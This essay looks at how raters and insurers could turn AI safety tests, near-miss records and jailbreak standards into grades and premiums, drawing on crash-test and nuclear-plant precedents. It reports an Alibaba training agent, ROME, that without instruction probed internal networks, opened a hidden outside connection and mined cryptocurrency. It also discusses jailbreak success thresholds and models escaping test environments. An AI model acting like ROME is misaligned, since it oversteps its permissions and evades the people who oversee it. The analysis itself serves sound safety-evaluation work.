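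Attackers don't always pick the model with the weakest safeguards. The group that Anthropic caught used Claude, presumably because it was good at the work. If capable models attract more skilled attackers, a company could improve its safeguards and still see more attacks because its next model was more capable.

If two companies had the same number of users and equally good tracing, but one caused harm at twice the rate of the other, a rater would need about 70 traced incidents across the two to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Raters could feasibly collect that many for fraud or common cyberattacks, but not for catastrophes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted that nobody had validated their results against incidents in real use.

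### A substitute that failed and one that worked

Fleming and DeMets describe a heart-drug trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), that shows how badly a plausible substitute measure can fail. Before the main comparison, doctors gave each patient one of the drugs to confirm that it suppressed irregular heartbeats, the substitute measure for deaths. Only patients who passed this test entered the comparison.

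*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 8.3% of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 3.5% of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died from them, compared with 16 on placebo.

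Safety training could fail in a similar way if it suppressed the signs of a problem without fixing the problem, for example by teaching a model to refuse anything that resembles a test. The drugs made patients more likely to die, but there is no evidence that such training makes models more dangerous. The drug case is more useful as a lesson about method, because doctors had good reasons to trust the drugs and only a comparison that counted deaths showed that they were wrong.

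Crash-test ratings have held up when compared with recorded harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, drives a heavy barrier into the side of a car and rates the protection as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), the institute's Teoh and Lund checked the ratings against ten years of American crashes. They calculated the share of drivers who died in driver's-side crashes, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

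| Rating | Driver's risk of death compared with a poor-rated vehicle |
|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower |

The ratings put the vehicles in the right order, although the difference between acceptable and good was small. Teoh and Lund included only vehicles with side airbags as standard, so the ratings reflected more than whether a car had airbags.

Several conditions that AI raters lack made this check possible for cars. The test reproduces the event that kills people. Police also record crashes in which nobody dies, so researchers can calculate the share of crashes that are fatal, and the make and model of a wrecked car are easy to identify. Car models stay on the road for years, while AI companies replace their models within months. Attackers also seek out weak AI models, whereas a poor rating doesn't make a car more likely to be hit.

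A rater could apply part of this method to common misuse. The nearest equivalent of a crash is a serious attempt at misuse, and only developers can count those. If several developers defined a serious attempt the same way and let an outsider check their logs, a rater could compare each model's earlier test scores with the share of attempts that succeeded. This wouldn't work for open models, because nobody has the logs.

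Even a test that predicts deaths can miss weaknesses in what it doesn't cover. In 2016 the same highway institute took seven small SUVs that had good ratings in a crash test of the driver's front corner and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one earned a good rating there. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side that the original test measured.

### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because something stopped it. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and in real use with defences in place. That makes them another possible intermediate outcome, closer to harm than a benchmark score.

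During routine training at Alibaba, an agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall flagged the unusual traffic before the research team noticed it. The harm was slight, but an agent with worse aims could have used the same connection to steal data or copy itself elsewhere.

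Counting near misses would mislead a rater in a particular way, because better defences turn harms into near misses. Suppose two companies each have 100 dangerous failures a year. Company A stops 90 of them in time, so it has 90 near misses and 10 harms. Company B stops 50, so it has 50 near misses and 50 harms. B has fewer near misses and five times as much harm. The share of failures that a company stops is a better measure:

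share stopped = near misses ÷ (near misses + harms)

This gives 90% for A and 50% for B. It still leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and a company could raise its share by reporting many trivial near misses. A common threshold for what counts and protection for the people who report would help with the second problem. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots, who get some protection from penalties for reporting. AI companies have an incentive not to report if each report lowers their rating.

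No catastrophe has happened, so the share stopped is 100% at every company, and a rater would have to look at how close each event came to one. The rater could record how many defences had failed and how many were left. By that standard, a model breaking out of a test environment and reaching the open internet is worse than an attempt that failed at the first barrier, even if neither did any damage. The rater should also consider who or what caught the event. With ROME, a general-purpose firewall caught what the people training the agent should have caught, and it might have missed an agent that sent less traffic.

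A company's response to the misuse it detects is also informative. According to reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI staff flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call them. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's systems failed to detect, and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge eight months after the ban. OpenAI has since apologised and made its rules for contacting the police more flexible. Until the day of the attack, the case would have counted as misuse the company had stopped. A rater could sample such cases and check whether banned users came back, which would test the safeguard before anyone was hurt.

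## Using test results in ratings and insurance premiums

A rater has to turn test results into a grade, and an insurer has to turn the grade into a price. In outline, the price is

premium = chance of a loss × size of the loss + expenses + a margin for uncertainty

An insurer can use a grade to adjust its estimate of the chance of a loss. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much more often careful companies get good grades than careless ones do. No test measures the chance of a loss directly, so an attack success rate of 4% does not mean a 4% chance of a loss the insurer covers.

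### Three ways to build a grade

With a weighted score, the rater gives each test a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone can check the sum, and a company can see in advance which improvements will raise its grade. But strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose company A scores 95 out of 100 for fraud, privacy and cyberattack but 20 for biology, while company B scores 75 for all four. With equal weights, A averages about 76 and ranks above B, although A's biological safeguards barely work. A company can also put all its effort into whichever test is cheapest to improve.

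A minimum standard avoids this because a company must pass every part of it. But it treats a company that narrowly fails the same as one that fails badly, and it doesn't reward companies for doing better than required.

The AI Safety Index lets its expert graders choose the weights. Experts can discount a score that looks gamed, or spot that a zero on a bias test is probably a software fault, but nobody else can reproduce their grades. With a small panel, the grades also depend partly on chance. If individual experts' grades for a domain typically vary by 0.7 points, the average of four experts will typically vary by 0.35, or about one step on the scale, such as from a C+ to a B−. That much variation is tolerable in a public report card but harder to defend when the grade sets an insurance premium.

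### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is the clearest example of a minimum standard for AI models. Timm and colleagues published it with their jailbreak tests in July 2026. It requires safeguards good enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In the tests, a jailbreak counts as reliable if it meets the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak.

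Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failures, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass because it proves that known methods can break the model, while a pass shows only that the attacks tried didn't work.

The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so it is hard for a company to argue that the standard is unreasonable. Courts often look at an industry's usual precautions in a similar way when they decide whether a company was careless. Both approaches set a low standard if the whole industry is careless.

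Two details would matter a great deal if money depended on the result. An attack must work on 54 of the 72 requests to meet the 75% bar, so a model could pass even if hundreds of attacks each worked on 53. A rule of "no universal jailbreaks" also gets harder to pass as testers try more attacks, so the rater has to fix the number of attacks in advance. If one attack in 1,000 works, a random sample of 100 attacks will include a working one about 10% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

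*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover models that fail and use finer measurements to set prices for those that pass.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an insurer knows that a developer is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, or risky, with a 1% yearly risk. Before any test, the expected yearly risk is 0.55%. Safe developers pass the test 90% of the time, and risky ones pass 60% of the time.

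Among companies that pass, the share that are safe is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The expected risk after a pass is therefore

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%

That justifies a discount of about 16%. If risky companies learn to game the test and pass 85% of the time, the discount falls to about 2%. The table also includes a much harder test, which only 10% of risky companies pass.

| | Original test | Gamed test | Harder test |
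|---|---|---|---|
| Safe companies that pass | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Risky companies that pass | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| Expected risk after a pass | 0.46% | 0.54% | 0.19% |
| Change in price after a pass | −16% | −2% | −65% |
| Expected risk after a failure | 0.82% | 0.64% | 0.91% |
| Change in price after a failure | +49% | +16% | +65% |

These percentages apply to the part of the premium that covers expected losses. On $1 billion of cover that a catastrophe would use up entirely, this part is $5.5 million before the test and $4.6 million after a pass. If the insurer adds $5 million to each figure for expenses and uncertainty, a pass lowers the total premium from $10.5 million to $9.6 million, and the discount shrinks to 9%.

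The original test would also do little to encourage safety. A risky company that became safe would cut its expected losses by $9 million a year, but its premium would fall by only about $1.1 million on average, because its chance of passing would rise from 60% to 90% and passing lowers the premium by $3.6 million. Gaming the test would save it nearly as much, $0.9 million. With the harder test, becoming safe would save it about $5.8 million.

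All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The pass rates are the hardest to find, because an insurer would need to know which companies were risky before it could measure how often they pass the tests.

### Why a clean record counts for so little

Insurers usually learn about a customer from past claims. Because a short record can be lucky, they use credibility weighting, which mixes the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

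estimated loss rate = Z × own loss rate + (1 − Z) × average loss rate

The weight Z runs from 0 to 1. A standard formula for it is

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of years on record. To find k, the insurer divides the typical variance in one customer's results from year to year by the variance between customers' true loss rates. If luck swamps the real differences between customers, k is large and the record gets little weight.

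In the example, the variance within a company is about 0.00545 and the variance between companies is about 0.00002, so k is about 269. Five years without a catastrophe get a weight of 5 ÷ 274, or 1.8%, and lower the estimated risk from 0.55% to 0.54%. The company's own record would reach a weight of 50% only after about 269 years.

The same formula gives a very different result for common losses. If careful companies average 5 data-leak claims a year and careless ones 15, and each company's yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, k is 0.4 and a single year's record gets a weight of 71%. An insurer can therefore price leaks from claims, but it needs other evidence to price catastrophes.

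Tests could supply this evidence. In the example, a pass on the original test is as informative as about 45 years without a catastrophe, and even a pass on the gamed test is as informative as about six. Old claims also become less informative as models change, which the podcast Security & GRC Decoded gives as a reason traditional cyber insurers struggle with AI.

### How nuclear insurers use grades

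Safety grades have affected American nuclear operators' insurance premiums for decades. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, described INPO's methods in 2011. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site every two years, plus several weeks on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

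The operators insure their plants through their own mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The commission reported that sites with top grades from experts paid lower premiums, but did not say how much lower. NEIL also required operators to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight as a condition of cover.

NEIL covers plant damage, decontamination and power interruptions, but not harm to the public. Some of these losses happen without a meltdown, so NEIL has a better chance of checking the grades against claims than an insurer of AI catastrophes would. Its members also have unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's yearly premium if it runs short of money, although it has never done so. AI companies have no comparable arrangement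 that would make them pay for losses caused by a rival's carelessness.

The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes a separate rating that sorts reactors into five categories, using inspection findings and indicators that operators report every quarter. Nuclear News (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category for 2025, so an insurer can't use the rating to distinguish between those 90. The NRC checks whether plants meet its rules, which makes its top category much like a minimum standard. INPO's grades are more useful for comparing plants above that minimum.

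Even so, the number of reactors in the top category depends partly on how thoroughly inspectors look for problems. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut direct inspection hours under the main programme by 38%. Less inspection would probably produce fewer findings and better ratings at plants that had not changed. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the regulator's chairman has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. This increases reliance on INPO, whose membership is voluntary. By April, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An AI rating that depends on voluntary access could similarly miss new companies unless insurers or customers insisted on it.

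INPO executive Jeff Place says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that just under 70% of stations are in the rating category that needs the least attention, and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030. INPO could meet this target if plants improved or if it graded them more generously.

### What reactor operators can measure

Nuclear raters can quantify near misses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes how its staff review equipment failures and other events, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that each would have led to severe damage to the reactor core. They call an event a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. They counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year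 period since the programme began.

These figures can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the overall ratings. Sixteen precursors in three years involved emergency diesel generators, equalling the programme's record, yet 92 of 94 reactors were in the top category in July 2025.

The calculation works because engineers know which pumps, valves and generators must fail before a core melts, and have long records of how often each part fails. Nobody has such a model for AI. When an AI agent escapes from a test environment, no one can calculate whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a billion. A rater can count the remaining defences, but doesn't know how likely each was to fail, or whether one flaw would have defeated them all.

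Reactors are also easier to compare. Place says that every station INPO monitors now reports the same data, though this began only about three years ago, more than four decades after INPO did. AI developers don't yet have a shared way to count even attempted misuse. They could agree on common definitions much sooner than anyone could build a model of how catastrophes happen.

### Insurance for AI products

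Some insurers already tie AI cover to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025, planning to combine a safety standard, audits and insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers, like those who run the crash tests used to rate cars. In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says the policy covers financial losses from false statements by an AI agent, leaks of data and unauthorised advice. AIUC uses technical tests and red teaming to score a company against about 50 requirements.

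These are ordinary business losses, and AIUC's standard certifies a particular AI agent. A certificate for a customer-service agent is little evidence of whether the underlying model would help someone make a weapon. According to *Gallagher Re: AI Risks Expose Gaps in Insurance Coverage*, liability usually falls on the business that uses an AI system rather than on the developer, so the companies that buy this insurance often can't fix the model. But they can switch to a better one, and a premium that depended on the model's test results would give them a reason to.

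The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC as certifying, auditing and insuring AI agents. Combining these roles could either encourage or discourage honest testing. An insurer that pays claims has a good reason to test honestly, because it loses money on careless customers. But a business that earns fees from certificates and passes the claims on to other insurers would gain from certifying more customers. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* also reports that AIUC's founders include people from Anthropic and that one of Anthropic's founders invested in it. These ties would be an obvious conflict of interest if AIUC ever graded AI developers against one another.

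The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re doubts that today's tests are fit for setting premiums. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, argues that benchmarks measure what a model can do, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers would suffer the same failure at once (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). He adds that training models to do well on the same benchmarks could make them more alike, so that they fail together.

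A grade for each company can't capture the danger of one flaw hitting many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If every customer uses the same model and one flaw would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected loss per policy is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital and has to charge for it. It would have to know which model each customer uses and limit how many customers depend on any one model.

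Pocock also says that a model "cannot be meaningfully priced" if no independent party can evaluate it, and gives Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as an example. This is too strong, because insurers can price uncertainty by charging more for it. In the example, a company that refused the test could pay the premium for a failure. But his underlying complaint is fair, because careful companies would then pay for uncertainty they may not be able to remove. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest, as it expects AI liability insurance to be a major source of growth, but its main request is sensible. Reinsurance News reports that Gallagher Re wants tests with realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as models change.

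### When a grade expires

AIUC's certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the company repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit but slow compared with the pace of AI development. For example, FAR.AI began testing four companies' flagship models in the week of 29 June 2026, and by the week of 13 July it was testing newer models from three of those companies.

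An old grade is some evidence about a new model from the same company. If each new version has a 70% chance of keeping its predecessor's level of risk, and is otherwise as likely to be risky as an untested model, the 16% discount for passing the original test should fall to about 11% after one new version and 6% after three. The insurer should also look at each area of risk separately, since Grok 4.5 resisted expert-guided attacks better than Grok 4.3 in biology but not in the other areas.

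A sensible policy would attach the grade to a named model and its safeguards, and require the company to report any change to either. The rater could run a short test after small changes and a full one after a new model or a major change to the filters, since requiring a full retest after every minor update would discourage companies from fixing flaws quickly. The old premium discount would shrink until the new result arrived.

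### Disputes and appeals

Once a poor grade costs companies money, they will challenge it, and sometimes they will be right. FAR.AI's procedure let the companies point out factual errors before publication and had people relabel disputed responses without seeing the earlier verdicts. A rater could handle appeals similarly, by showing the company in confidence the responses that were marked as failures and having new readers mark them without knowing whose model produced them.

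Rerunning the whole test is riskier. If every company that fails can retake the test, the share of risky companies that eventually pass rises from 60% to 84%, and the discount that a pass justifies falls from 16% to about 7%. A rater should therefore replace the old result with the new one only if something went wrong with the original test, and otherwise combine the two.

Appeals also push grades upwards, because no company appeals against a grade that is too high. Suppose 10 grades out of 100 are wrong, five too high and five too low. A perfect appeals process would correct the five low ones and leave the five high ones in place. The rater can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of passes as carefully as it checks appeals.

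Expert grades are the hardest to appeal, since a company can show that a number is wrong but not that an expert should have given a fact less weight. The experts would have to publish their reasons so that a second panel could check them against the evidence.

### Higher stakes and candour

Higher stakes may also make companies less willing to admit problems. In the pricing example, a company that passed the test would pay $3.6 million more a year if it then reported a flaw that changed the result to a failure. This would give managers a reason not to look for such flaws and staff a reason not to write them down.

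INPO deals with this by keeping its results secret. Its chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report says that frank conversations with plant staff depend on assuring them that INPO will use what they say "privately and constructively". Operators may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, though INPO gives copies to NEIL. Grades have therefore been used to price insurance while staff remained candid, at least when the insured companies own the insurer.

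Keeping grades secret also has drawbacks. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Several top executives lost their jobs, but not until 1988, after the NRC had ordered a shutdown. Customers also can't use secret grades to choose a supplier, and outsiders can't check whether the grading is fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

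An AI rater could separate evidence that depends on the developer's candour from evidence that doesn't. The results of outside attacks on a released model don't depend on it, so the rater can publish them and insurers can base prices on them. Reports of near misses and internal test failures do, so the insurer could receive those in confidence and agree not to raise the premium because of a problem the company reported promptly and fixed. It could then penalize only companies that hid a problem, for instance by refusing a claim that arose from a flaw they knew about but didn't report.
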